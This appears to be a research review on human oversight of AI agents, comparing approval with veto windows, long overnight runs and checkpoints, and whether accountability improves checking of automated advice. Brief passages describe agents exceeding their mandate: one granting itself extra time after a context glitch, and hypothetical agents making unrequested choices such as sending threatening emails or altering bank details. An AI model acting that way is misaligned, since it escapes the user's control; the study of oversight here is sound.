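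The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give everyone the same agent and task, and have some people approve each command and others approve a single plan. Only some people would be offered an alternative that could prevent harm, and another group would be offered a false alternative that could not. The agent would then make the same harmful mistake for everyone, and participants would rate how responsible they felt for it. If people with the false alternative felt as responsible as those with the real one, designers could not use high ratings as evidence that an approval step gives people any control.

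## Does it matter whether people must approve an action or may only veto it?

Suppose a supplier sends the manager an invoice for €900, and her AI agent prepares the payment. Under active approval, the agent pays only if she says yes. With a veto window, it pays in ten minutes unless she says no. She gets the same message and can give the same two answers in both cases, so the arrangements differ only in what happens if she doesn't answer.

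| What the manager does | Active approval | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes | Agent pays | Agent pays |
| Says no | Agent doesn't pay | Agent doesn't pay |
| Says nothing | Agent doesn't pay | Agent pays after ten minutes |

Engineers have distinguished approval from veto for almost fifty years. The usual source is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. It gave rise to a scale of levels of automation, which runs from a human who does everything to a computer that ignores the human. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces a ten-level version. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7, only one step beyond the veto, the human has no say beforehand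 and is told after the computer acts.

In aviation, active approval is called management by consent. The counterpart of the veto window is management by exception, in which the automation can start actions on its own and the human steps in if something looks wrong. This term is broader because it applies whether or not there is a fixed time for objecting.

### Why silence might reduce felt responsibility

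People judge someone more severely for causing harm by acting than for allowing the same harm by not acting. Spranca, Minsk and Baron demonstrated this tendency, known as omission bias, in 1991, and later replications support it. If people judge themselves the same way, the manager should feel more responsible for a fraudulent payment if she approved it than if she let the ten minutes run out without vetoing it.

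The prediction reverses when the harm comes from not paying. If the office loses power because the electricity company's invoice went unpaid, she could have caused this under active approval just by saying nothing. With a veto window, she would have had to reject the payment. Omission bias therefore implies that people feel less responsible for whatever happens by default, not that approval makes them feel more responsible in general.

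People also tend to keep defaults, so the choice between approval and veto can change which invoices get paid as well as how the manager feels about them. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* lists several possible reasons for a passive choice: the default may look like a suggestion, staying passive usually takes less effort, and people may not know that they have a choice or may not have time to make it. Someone who stays silent because they didn't know or didn't have time has not expressed a preference.

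### Can people feel agency over something they let happen?

People can feel involved in an outcome even when they do nothing. In *Something from nothing*, Weller, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) gave 33 people a virtual pinball machine. An arrow showed which way the machine would launch the ball, and pressing a key sent it the other way. This resembles a veto, since the machine followed its default unless the participant stepped in. A coloured signal showed participants whether they could choose freely, had to press or had to refrain. On some trials, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they felt they had caused the ball's movement.

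| | Pressed the key | Did not press |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | 76.5 | 57.7 |
| Following an instruction | 46.8 | 17.9 |

People who freely let the default stand felt that they had caused the outcome, though less than when they freely pressed the key. When they had to refrain from pressing it, their ratings were no different from those on trials where the ball moved before they could act. Responsibility ratings followed a similar pattern, but people rated how responsible they felt for their own action or non-action, not for where the ball went.

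A second experiment used tones instead of a ball and measured intentional binding, here a shift in when people perceived the tone. The shift was 73 milliseconds when people had caused the tone by pressing a key and 23 milliseconds when they had caused it by not pressing. Compared with tones they could not control, people rated their causation 80.5 points higher when they pressed, but only 16.5 points higher when they caused the tone by not pressing. The agency people feel over an omission evidently depends a lot on the task.

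Tones were harder to predict after a non-action, which might have weakened binding. In a third experiment, Weller and colleagues therefore had people announce their choice beforehand by moving a mouse pointer to the words "keypress" or "no keypress". They again found some binding for non-actions, but it was significant at only one of the three delays in each of two versions. This is weaker evidence about silence than it seems, because selecting "no keypress" with a mouse is itself an action, more like a manager clicking "let it go ahead" than ignoring a message.

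A veto raises a different problem because, when it succeeds, there is nothing to observe. *To prevent means to know* (Pfister, Tonn and colleagues, 2021) compared keypresses that caused a tone with keypresses that prevented a burst of unpleasant noise. Among the 93 people in the analysis, the perceived time of the keypress shifted by 27 milliseconds when it caused the tone and by about 5 milliseconds, which was not significant, when it prevented the noise. Ratings were equally high in both cases, but people rated how far they had caused the tone in one and how responsible they felt for the absence of noise in the other. A manager who stops a fraudulent payment may therefore feel responsible for saving the money even without a measurable shift in perceived timing (binding).

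### Choosing not to veto and failing to notice

Weller and colleagues argue that participants who left the pinball machine alone must have decided to do so, because each trial had two possible outcomes and participants knew which one would follow if they did nothing. This argument is convincing for a trial that lasts a couple of seconds and has the participant's full attention, but much less so for a ten-minute veto window on a working day.

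If the manager reads the message, thinks the invoice looks fine and puts her phone away, she has chosen not to veto the payment, but she has made no choice if she is in a meeting and finds the message an hour later. The agent's records may look identical either way. On one philosophical view, a person can intentionally leave something undone only if she has first considered doing it, and the manager in the meeting never considered stopping the payment.

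This matters for any comparison of the two arrangements. Suppose 100 fraudulent invoices arrive over several years. She reads the agent's messages about 60 of them in time and spots the fraud in 45. If the agent needs her approval, it pays the 15 she read and approved, and leaves the 40 she missed unpaid. If she can only veto payments, it pays all 55, although she considered only 15 of them.

Suppose she would rate her responsibility at 80 out of 100 for a bad invoice she approved, 60 for one she read and let through, and 20 for one she never saw. Her average would be 80 under approval and (15 × 60 + 40 × 20) / 55 ≈ 31 with a veto window. Of the 49-point difference, 20 points come from letting payments through instead of approving them, and 29 come from messages she didn't see.

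The ratings in this example are invented, and a real person might feel worse about a message she missed, especially if reading it was her job. Even active approval shows only that she responded, since after dozens of prompts she may have approved out of habit.

### What pilots prefer and what they miss

Airline pilots have worked with both arrangements. In a survey, 206 pilots strongly preferred management by consent (the automation acts only if they approve), most often because it gave them control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception (the automation acts unless they veto it) when time was short, they had a lot to do, or the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both.

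The shift is understandable, because a busy pilot doesn't want to confirm every minor adjustment, but time pressure and a heavy workload also make it harder to notice an action that needs stopping. Low stakes are a better reason to give up consent, because a missed mistake does little damage.

Requiring consent didn't ensure that pilots made informed decisions. In a simulator study, 30 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out incorrectly. Pilots often failed to notice these conflicts and so let the automation do things they should have refused, particularly under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. An AI agent could cause the same kind of error if it asked to pay an invoice and also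 changed the supplier's saved bank details. All the pilots had to approve the automation's actions, so the study can't show whether they would have missed more conflicts with only a veto.

A veto can also be hard to use even after people have noticed a problem. Dekker and Woods brought together four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work through incidents in a proposed system. In this system, aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio just after reporting that it was starting to climb, as a wave of rush-hour traffic approached.

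One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft immediately. Others objected that this would overload them and might keep the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. They considered controlling only the aircraft at the front, but that would have mixed two kinds of control in the same airspace. A general warning would have helped little because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. They eventually talked themselves out of intervening, and one suggested that the pilots could see the problem better on their own displays.

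Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, controllers have too little evidence to justify overriding the pilots. Once they have the evidence, they may have too little time to do anything useful. Controllers also have difficulty learning from experience, because an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary. The study used one small group working with static maps and no time limit, in a system that did not yet exist, so it shows how the problem arises but not how common it is.

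The manager would face a milder version of this problem if the invoice named a bank account she didn't recognise. With a veto window, she could stop the payment and perhaps annoy an honest supplier, or phone to check and risk the payment going through before she finished. Under active approval, she could take all afternoon to check, because the agent would not pay until she approved. When she is unsure, the payment therefore tends to go through with a veto window but not under active approval. A button that paused the countdown without rejecting the payment would remove much of this difference.

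Dekker and Woods recommend that automation keep people informed when it is having difficulty, instead of sounding an alarm once it reaches a fixed limit. An agent could follow this advice by pointing out that the account number was new. A countdown alone would show the manager how long she had but not what to look for.

### From approving to interrupting

People who use AI agents a lot seem to move from consent towards exception. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code when the product still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work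 by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

Anthropic suggests that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions fits this. However, all of these users had signed up within the previous five months, so those who had reached 750 sessions were unusually heavy users and may have behaved differently from the start. Not every interruption was a veto. People gave missing information or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

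Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Some were presumably watching and saw nothing wrong, while others may not have been watching. The figures don't distinguish between the two, so they don't show how often users decided not to interrupt.

People who are new to agents seem to want a final say over at least some actions. Pochampally and colleagues call it *delegation regret* when users regret that an agent did more than they would have authorised. Of their 20 students, 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview of the email to the professor. Eight were also surprised that the agent had saved a file while planning their schedule, a much less serious action.

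The evidence that students regretted delegating is weaker than the evidence that they wanted a confirmation. The researchers cite the students' high ratings for wanting the agent to ask first as a sign of regret, but a person can want to be asked without regretting what happened. The agent gave students neither an approval step nor a veto window, so it is unclear whether a brief chance to cancel, like the few seconds some email programs allow after pressing "send", would have satisfied them.

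*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults, who often favoured letting AI do much of a task while they kept some involvement, oversight or final authority. Either approval or a veto could count as final authority, so the survey also leaves the question open.

### Deciding in advance

Before an agent proposes anything, people can also decide what it may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond what the user had asked for.

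One group approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. A third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. "Never" is in effect a veto given in advance, while "ask" still requires the user to approve the action.

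The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the agent asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions (67%). People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones, and those helped by the model approved 46%.

These percentages aren't quite comparable, because people who had chosen "never" received no prompts for those actions, and those who did may have been more permissive. But even after adding the actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 148 of 245 unrequested actions (60%) went ahead in the group that wrote rules, still well above 40%. Some members of this group joined later without random assignment, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap. Some may also have been happy to have the $12 travel insurance that the agent offered to buy, though the task did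 not call for it.

People who kept the right to approve actions did not necessarily use it to refuse them. Participants in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable differences between groups, although those who wrote rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. Yan did not measure felt responsibility.

Programmers with more experience of approval prompts are more willing to give up approving each action. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing it to run certain shell commands without asking. Participants in Yan's experiment spent about eleven minutes on the whole study, and they might have chosen "allow" more often after a few weeks of answering prompts.

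### How to compare approval with a veto

None of these studies compared how responsible people felt for the result under active approval and under a veto window. Researchers could do so by having people supervise an agent that pays invoices for a small business. They would randomly assign each person to approval or veto and give everyone the same information and time to respond.

The experiment would also need to distinguish people who chose not to respond from those who weren't paying attention. Half of the people in each arrangement could be required to press a button marked "seen" before the time for answering began. The button would neither approve nor stop the payment, but anyone who pressed it and then said nothing would at least have known they had a choice. Before learning how each invoice turned out, everyone would also report whether they had considered it.

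One invoice would be fraudulent but look normal, so nearly everyone would let the agent pay it. Another would be genuine but look suspicious, and leaving it unpaid would get the electricity cut off. After each loss, participants would rate how much they had caused it, how responsible they felt and how obliged they felt to put it right.

If people feel less responsible with a veto window only because they miss messages, the difference for the fraudulent invoice should largely disappear among those who pressed "seen". If staying silent itself makes people feel less responsible, the difference should remain for the invoice and reverse for the electricity bill. People with a veto window would then feel more responsible for the power cut, because they had to say no to cause it.

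## Does a long delay between authorization and outcome weaken felt responsibility?

An AI agent may finish a task hours after its user approves it and take hundreds of steps that nobody watches. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which agents carried out research projects on their own. They worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft, and one run spent up to 6.3 more hours waiting because of usage limits. The human only supplied an access key and opened a terminal. The agents received no research advice and never asked for permission.

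Runs that long are still unusual, and long tasks often need human help. In January 2026, only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted more than 45 minutes, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that more than half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that by October, agents completed 35% of tasks of that size without intervention, up from 13% in March.

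Those hours are the time a person would need, so they are a poor guide to how long the user waits. In preliminary experiments for *AgentTime* (2026), two coding agents rebuilt existing programs, which can take people hours or days. One agent took 85 minutes on average and the other 17.5, although their programs passed similar shares of the tests (65.1% and 60.5%).

The experiments on delay and agency used delays of seconds or less, so applying their results to an overnight run is an extrapolation. Some of their measures cannot be used over delays that long.

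### Time estimates stop working after a few seconds

Early studies of binding used delays well under a second. Humphreys and Buehner (2009), in *Magnitude estimation reveals temporal binding at super-second intervals*, asked people to put a number on how long an interval had seemed, and found binding at delays of more than a second. Dewey and Knoblich point out that this is much longer than the brief window in which the brain's motor predictions are thought to operate. Binding at these delays may therefore come from a belief that the action caused the outcome, which someone who leaves an agent working overnight can also have.

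Researchers still can't use binding to study her. Caspar and colleagues (2022) note that when an outcome comes more than four seconds after an action, changes in the sense of agency no longer produce measurable changes in time estimates. They therefore left time estimates out of their scanner experiment, in which the shock came 2.5 to 6 seconds after the keypress. If a user estimated the length of a nine-hour run, her answer would depend on when she went to bed and whether she had looked at a clock.

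Even a short delay can remove binding without changing how people rate their agency. In one experiment in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, binding was present with a delay of 200 milliseconds, absent at 400 and reversed at 600. Participants' ratings of their agency did not differ significantly between the three delays.

In the scanner experiment, commanders rated their responsibility for the outcomes of their orders at over 80% despite the delay of several seconds, so felt responsibility can survive delays that are too long for time estimates. But the researchers did not compare short delays with long ones, and commanders could see what their order had done on live video of the victim's hand.

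### How delay affects people's judgements

When researchers compare delays, ratings of agency usually fall as the delay grows. In *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency*, 58 people rated their agency on a scale from 1 to 9. The table gives the average ratings for one of the three blocks of trials.

| Delay before the outcome | Active trials | Passive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 5.68 | 2.53 |
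| 750 ms | 5.43 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 ms | 5.43 | 2.57 |
| 1,250 ms | 5.16 | 2.71 |

Whether people had acted affected their ratings far more than how long they waited. The extra three quarters of a second lowered ratings on active trials by about half a point, while being passive lowered them by about three points.

The decline in ratings must level off at some point, at least when people know what their action was supposed to do, but we can't tell from these data at what delay that happens. If ratings kept falling at the same rate, they would reach the bottom of the scale after about seven seconds, yet someone who posts a letter on Monday doesn't doubt on Thursday that she sent it.

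Other experiments suggest that the effect of delay depends on what is delayed. In *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome*, people said "it was me" less often as delays grew from 100 to 600 milliseconds, and the decline was steeper when the outcome came late than when a virtual hand moved late. There is no single delay at which agency disappears. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment*, a review, notes that long delays and unpredictable delays both weaken agency, but that people in one experiment still attributed a movement to themselves when it appeared 1,100 milliseconds late.

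This variation may arise partly because people treat a delay as evidence that something else caused the outcome, as they might if a lamp came on a minute after they pressed a switch. Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson reported in 1989 that people failed to discover that their keypress was causing an event on a screen when the delay exceeded about two seconds. Buehner and Jon May later found that delay impaired such judgements much less when people knew that one was possible, and that changing the instructions could remove its effect altogether. Haering and Kiesel (2015), in *Was it me when it happened too early?*, likewise concluded that people's experience of delayed effects shapes their sense of agency.

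A person who starts an overnight task expects to wait until morning, and the agent's records usually show clearly which request led to the result. The delay should therefore do little to weaken her belief that her request caused it. This is the most reasonable reading of the evidence, but it extends findings about delays of seconds to delays of hours, and believing that one caused something differs from feeling responsible for it.

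She will also judge the night's work after learning how it turned out. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had people steer a dot that responded late to their commands. The target's colour changed unpredictably, and its colour when the dot arrived determined whether the trial counted as a success or a failure. People reported more control when the delay was shorter. They also reported more control after successes than after failures, although they had done almost the same thing in both. A user who finds excellent work in the morning may therefore feel she had more control over the run than one who finds poor work.

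### Time, steps and choices

When an agent runs for longer, the user waits longer, but the agent usually also takes more steps and makes more choices that the user did not foresee. In everyday life, these three things can vary separately. A letter may take three days to arrive without anyone changing a word of it. A row of dominoes can put a hundred steps between the push and the last fall, with nothing to decide along the way. If a man asks a friend to "say something nice" to his wife, the friend may speak within a second, but he chooses every word.

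The evidence is strongest for the effect of choices made by whoever carries out the task. In the 2018 keyboard experiment on orders, commanders felt less than half as responsible when the executor could decide freely as when she had to obey. Both conditions involved the same number of steps and only short delays, so the executor's freedom to choose was apparently enough to cause the difference. Observers who judged harm involving AI systems also saw the human as much less of a cause when the system had chosen the means.

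The effect of additional steps by themselves is harder to determine. Leaders apparently showed binding for a follower's keypress but not for the tone one step later, though that result has several possible explanations. An event between an action and its outcome can even strengthen the sense of control. In *Delayed Visual Feedback of One's Own Action Promotes Sense of Control*, ten people pressed a button and rated their control over a tone that followed. They felt more control when they saw their own action 0.2 or 0.4 seconds late than when they saw it immediately or not at all. Perhaps the delayed image helped connect the press to the tone. Additional steps may weaken felt responsibility mainly because each one gives the agent another chance to choose or to go wrong.

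Some of those choices are very hard to foresee. In three of the five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the software shortened the agent's conversation to save space. The agent then treated an old message as new and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. This did no harm, but the person who opened the terminal hardly authorised it in any meaningful sense.

People can also forget what they asked for when the delay lasts hours rather than seconds. A Fortune (2026) article on agents that work while their users sleep gives the example of an agent researching a question that its user had at 11 p.m. and then forgot. If an agent acts on a forgotten request, its user may be surprised to learn that she made it. Laboratory experiments with delays of a second or two cannot detect the effect of forgetting, because participants still remember pressing the key.

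### An overnight task with and without a checkpoint

Suppose the manager asks her agent at 6 p.m. to email a reminder to every customer with an overdue invoice, then goes home. The agent takes about 400 steps, including comparing bank records with invoices and drafting the emails. It also decides three things she never considered: that an invoice is overdue after 14 days, that customers who pay in instalments owe the full amount now, and that the reminders should threaten legal action. At 3 a.m. it sends 212 emails. When she arrives at work, she finds angry replies from 31 customers who were paying their instalments on time.

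Now suppose the agent does the same work but stops at 3 a.m. and waits for her approval before sending any emails, which is the step that nobody can undo. She approves them at 8.15 a.m., and they go out within a minute.

| | One request at 6 p.m. | Checkpoint before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Time between her last decision and the emails | 9 hours | Less than a minute |
| Steps after her last decision | About 400 | Only the sending |
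| Choices the agent made without her | 3 | 3 |
| Choices she can reject before the emails go out | None | Those the checkpoint shows her |

The checkpoint shortens the time and removes nearly all the steps between her last decision and the outcome. It doesn't change how many choices the agent made. If the message is only "212 reminders are ready. Send?", she still doesn't know about the instalments. If it also includes "31 of these customers pay in instalments, and I have counted them as owing the full amount", she can correct the mistake, and if she doesn't, the choice becomes partly hers.

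If the agent had instead asked her at 6.10 p.m. how to treat customers who pay in instalments, she would have made the choice that did the damage, though nearly nine hours and hundreds of steps would still have separated her answer from the emails. If choices affect felt responsibility more than time or steps do, she should feel more responsible after answering that question than after clicking "send" in the morning without knowing about the instalments. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction, and it rests on experiments in which the outcome came within seconds.

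The morning checkpoint can cover choices that neither she nor the agent raised the evening before, but finished work waits five hours for her to wake up. An early question avoids that wait, but only if the agent identifies something to ask.

Some people already work with a checkpoint like this. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a computer that starts a Claude Code session five times a day to work on eight of his software projects. The agents fix bugs and build features he requested the night before, but they submit their work as proposed changes, which he reviews and merges himself. This suits software well because a proposed change can wait until someone has time to read it.

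### Returning to finished work

The best evidence on what users experience when they return to a finished run is about how well they understand it, not how responsible they feel for it. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily. Their typical runs lasted from 5 minutes to more than 19 hours, and making sense of the results took them from half an hour to more than two hours. All 12 had difficulty working out what the agent had decided and why.

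Some users discovered important choices the agent had made only through luck or expertise. One found by accident that the agent had set a sample size of 20 instead of 2,000. Another noticed a suspicious result and traced it to a faulty condition in the code that had invalidated the whole experiment. A third had checked that the agent followed the plan but later found an error in how it had carried out one part. So even a user who approves a detailed plan in the evening may have to answer the next morning for choices the plan didn't mention.

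Everyone Suh and colleagues interviewed said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were useful, and less when they could not. One had become less willing to hand over long tasks after hidden decisions caused him trouble. He compared these decisions to forks in the road, and thought the agent should have told him when it picked one of five possible routes as a matter of taste. He evidently saw the choice as the agent's, although he had started the run. That fits the idea that unforeseen choices weaken felt responsibility, but the researchers did not ask about responsibility. He may have felt fully responsible for the result and delegated less for that reason.

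The Atlas system displays an agent's finished run as a branching tree, showing which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and why it ruled them out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the review much less work. They had the full transcript in both cases, so the improvement came from how the information was arranged.

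It is unclear whether seeing an agent's decisions afterwards would also make people feel more responsible for them. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) lists a similar question for future research: whether a record of prompts, edits and decisions strengthens people's feeling that the work is theirs. Such a record could strengthen or weaken the manager's feeling of responsibility, because it would show both her own request at 6 p.m. and the agent's decision about the instalments several hours later, in which she had no part.

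## Does telling people they must answer for a decision change how they decide?

A record of what an agent did overnight helps the user see what she is approving, and also lets other people ask her afterwards why she approved it. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one will have to justify a decision to someone else. In experiments, they create it by telling some participants beforehand that they will have to explain their decisions, often in an interview. Accountability differs from felt responsibility. The manager could dread her boss's questions about an email and still think it was the agent's fault, or feel awful about an email that nobody will ever ask about.

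### When accountability improves thinking

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how accountability affects judgements and choices. They concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically if they learn of it before making up their minds, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect to be asked more about how they decided than about how things turned out.

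The first two conditions matter because people tend to avoid mental effort. If they know the audience's opinion, the easiest way to prepare is to adopt it. If they don't, they have to anticipate objections from any direction, so they look harder at the evidence against their own view. People who have already decided are more likely to look for reasons they were right.

Philip Tetlock, the review's co-author, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He added that for accountability to help, people must also respect the audience.

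Suppose a director will ask the manager about the emails her AI agent sends. If she knows his view of AI, she can prepare without reading the emails carefully, by approving nearly everything if he is enthusiastic or rejecting anything unusual if he distrusts it. If she doesn't know his view, her best preparation is to read them carefully.

Professionals also adapt to their audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

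The third condition concerns the difference between process accountability, where people answer for how they decide, and outcome accountability, where they answer for the results. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so people can be sure that taking care will protect them only if they answer for their method. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that favour process accountability, but also points out gaps in the case for it. An obvious risk is that people will follow a procedure that looks good to an auditor but catches few mistakes.

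### Errors with an automated aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a flight task her research group used to study how people rely on machines. Students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. A computer aid announced most of these events. The students knew the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were.

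In one experiment with 80 students, the aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them (commission errors), although they could have caught the mistake by glancing at the map or gauges.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a flight simulation to test whether accountability reduces such errors. They made some people accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions, and both approaches reduced errors. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that both omission and commission errors fell.

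This success doesn't fit neatly with the advice to hold people accountable for the process, because performance and accuracy are results. The type of task may explain the mismatch. In the group's flight task, anyone who wanted to be accurate knew to check the gauges, whereas someone who wants an AI agent's work to be right often has no such reliable instrument.

Shah and Bliss (2017) also found a positive result in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Fifty-two students identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, but not among students who were accountable. With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

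By contrast, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The pilots, who flew computerised aircraft, were given flight scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Those who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after the main test showed no significant effect, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check and to describe themselves as accountable. Pilots also already answer for people's lives at work, so being told they were accountable in an experiment may have added little.

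### A test with AI recommendations

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) measured felt responsibility, checking and decision quality in one experiment. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs in turn, a dashboard rated ten applicants and participants chose the best five. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' details.

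The control group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that an AI system had produced the ratings, that similar systems sometimes make errors, and that they should check all relevant information. A third group read the basic description and a passage about European data-protection law. The passage said they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, stated "You are responsible for the selection decision", and told them they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

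| Average result | Control | Warning about errors | Responsible and must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Pages of fine detail opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Time reading applicants' chatbot interviews, second job | 15 s | 32 s | 18 s |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

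The third group reported feeling more responsible than the control group but did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. The warning increased some kinds of checking but didn't improve people's choices either. On average, all three groups chose more than four suitable applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement. The study counted suitable choices, so it doesn't show directly how often people accepted the dashboard's mistakes.

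The third group's higher ratings of felt responsibility may show only that they remembered the instruction. Participants rated a statement that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data-protection law, and only the third group had read about that law. The statement also says that they checked the dashboard, but the software's record of their clicks doesn't show that they did so significantly more than the control group.

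It is also uncertain whether the responsibility instruction affected checking. For the first job, the group given this instruction opened 2.2 more pages of fine detail than the control group, but the plausible range ran from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. That range includes the warning's effect of 6.9 more pages, so the experiment can't rule out that the instruction worked as well as the warning.

However, an earlier experiment by Skitka supports the same conclusion. She told some of 144 students that they could verify the aid's instructions, others that they must, and others about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the three groups followed 3.8, 3.3 and 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, and only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding "Verify" to each of the aid's messages made no difference, and none of these measures reduced omission errors.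 People seem to benefit more from knowing how a machine goes wrong than from being told they must check it.

### Following the AI because it is easier to defend

Accountability can even encourage people to accept bad advice, if they expect less blame for following a machine than for overruling it. Suppose the manager's agent recommends paying an invoice, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that the recommendation is wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, the director will be mildly annoyed (2 points of blame). If she overrules it and it was right, he will ask why she thought she knew better (10 points). Her expected blame is 1.2 points for following the recommendation and 4 points for overruling it, so she has a reason to follow it even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

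Following: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points

Overruling: 0.4 × 10 = 4 points

She can expect less blame if she pays, even though she thinks paying is probably a mistake. She would overrule the agent only if she were at least 83% sure that it was wrong, the point where her expected blame for following it, 2*p*, equals her expected blame for overruling it, 10(1 − *p*). If the director distrusted AI and blamed her 10 points for following bad advice and 2 for overruling good advice, the threshold would fall to 17%, and she would reject many good recommendations. Careful thought would not correct either bias, because she would be trying to minimize blame.

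*Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) similarly hypothesizes, but does not show, that teachers will check AI output more if they expect a competent audience to ask how they used it. It adds that the effect may be weaker or defensive if the audience is punitive or cares only about results.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) offers some indirect evidence from an experiment in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Those with more at stake took longer to decide. They also tended to be worse at sticking to their own correct answer when the AI contradicted it, though this second difference was not statistically significant. The experiment varied the stakes, not whether people had to justify themselves. So even if the difference is real, they may have followed the AI because they doubted their own judgement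 rather than because it gave them an excuse.

The result also shows a problem with using time to measure checking. A person can spend an extra minute worrying about a recommendation, or finding reasons to accept it, without looking at any evidence that could show it is wrong.

### From the instruction to the feeling to the checking

Companies that tell employees they are responsible for an AI system's work presumably hope that the instruction will make them feel responsible, and that this feeling will make them check the work. Kupfer and colleagues found some evidence that the instruction made people feel more responsible, but it had no significant effect on checking. They did not report whether people who felt more responsible checked more. They did find that people who opened more pages of fine detail tended to choose applicants who were more suitable (correlations of 0.49 and 0.34 for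 the two jobs).

Pilots who felt accountable checked more, which is evidence for that middle step. Skitka's experiment also provides some. Among the students who had the aid, those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (about 0.6). But they answered after the task, and students who had relied heavily on the aid might well have concluded that it had been responsible.

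In another study, people's behaviour changed without a clear change in how accountable they felt. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. The half who expected an interview afterwards shared more resources with their partner. According to Wilkins's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, they did not feel significantly better prepared to justify their decisions than the other half did. But feeling prepared is a poor measure of feeling accountable, because a person who expects difficult questions may feel accountable and badly prepared. The other half believed nobody was collecting data, so the experiment may have compared people who felt watched with people who did not.

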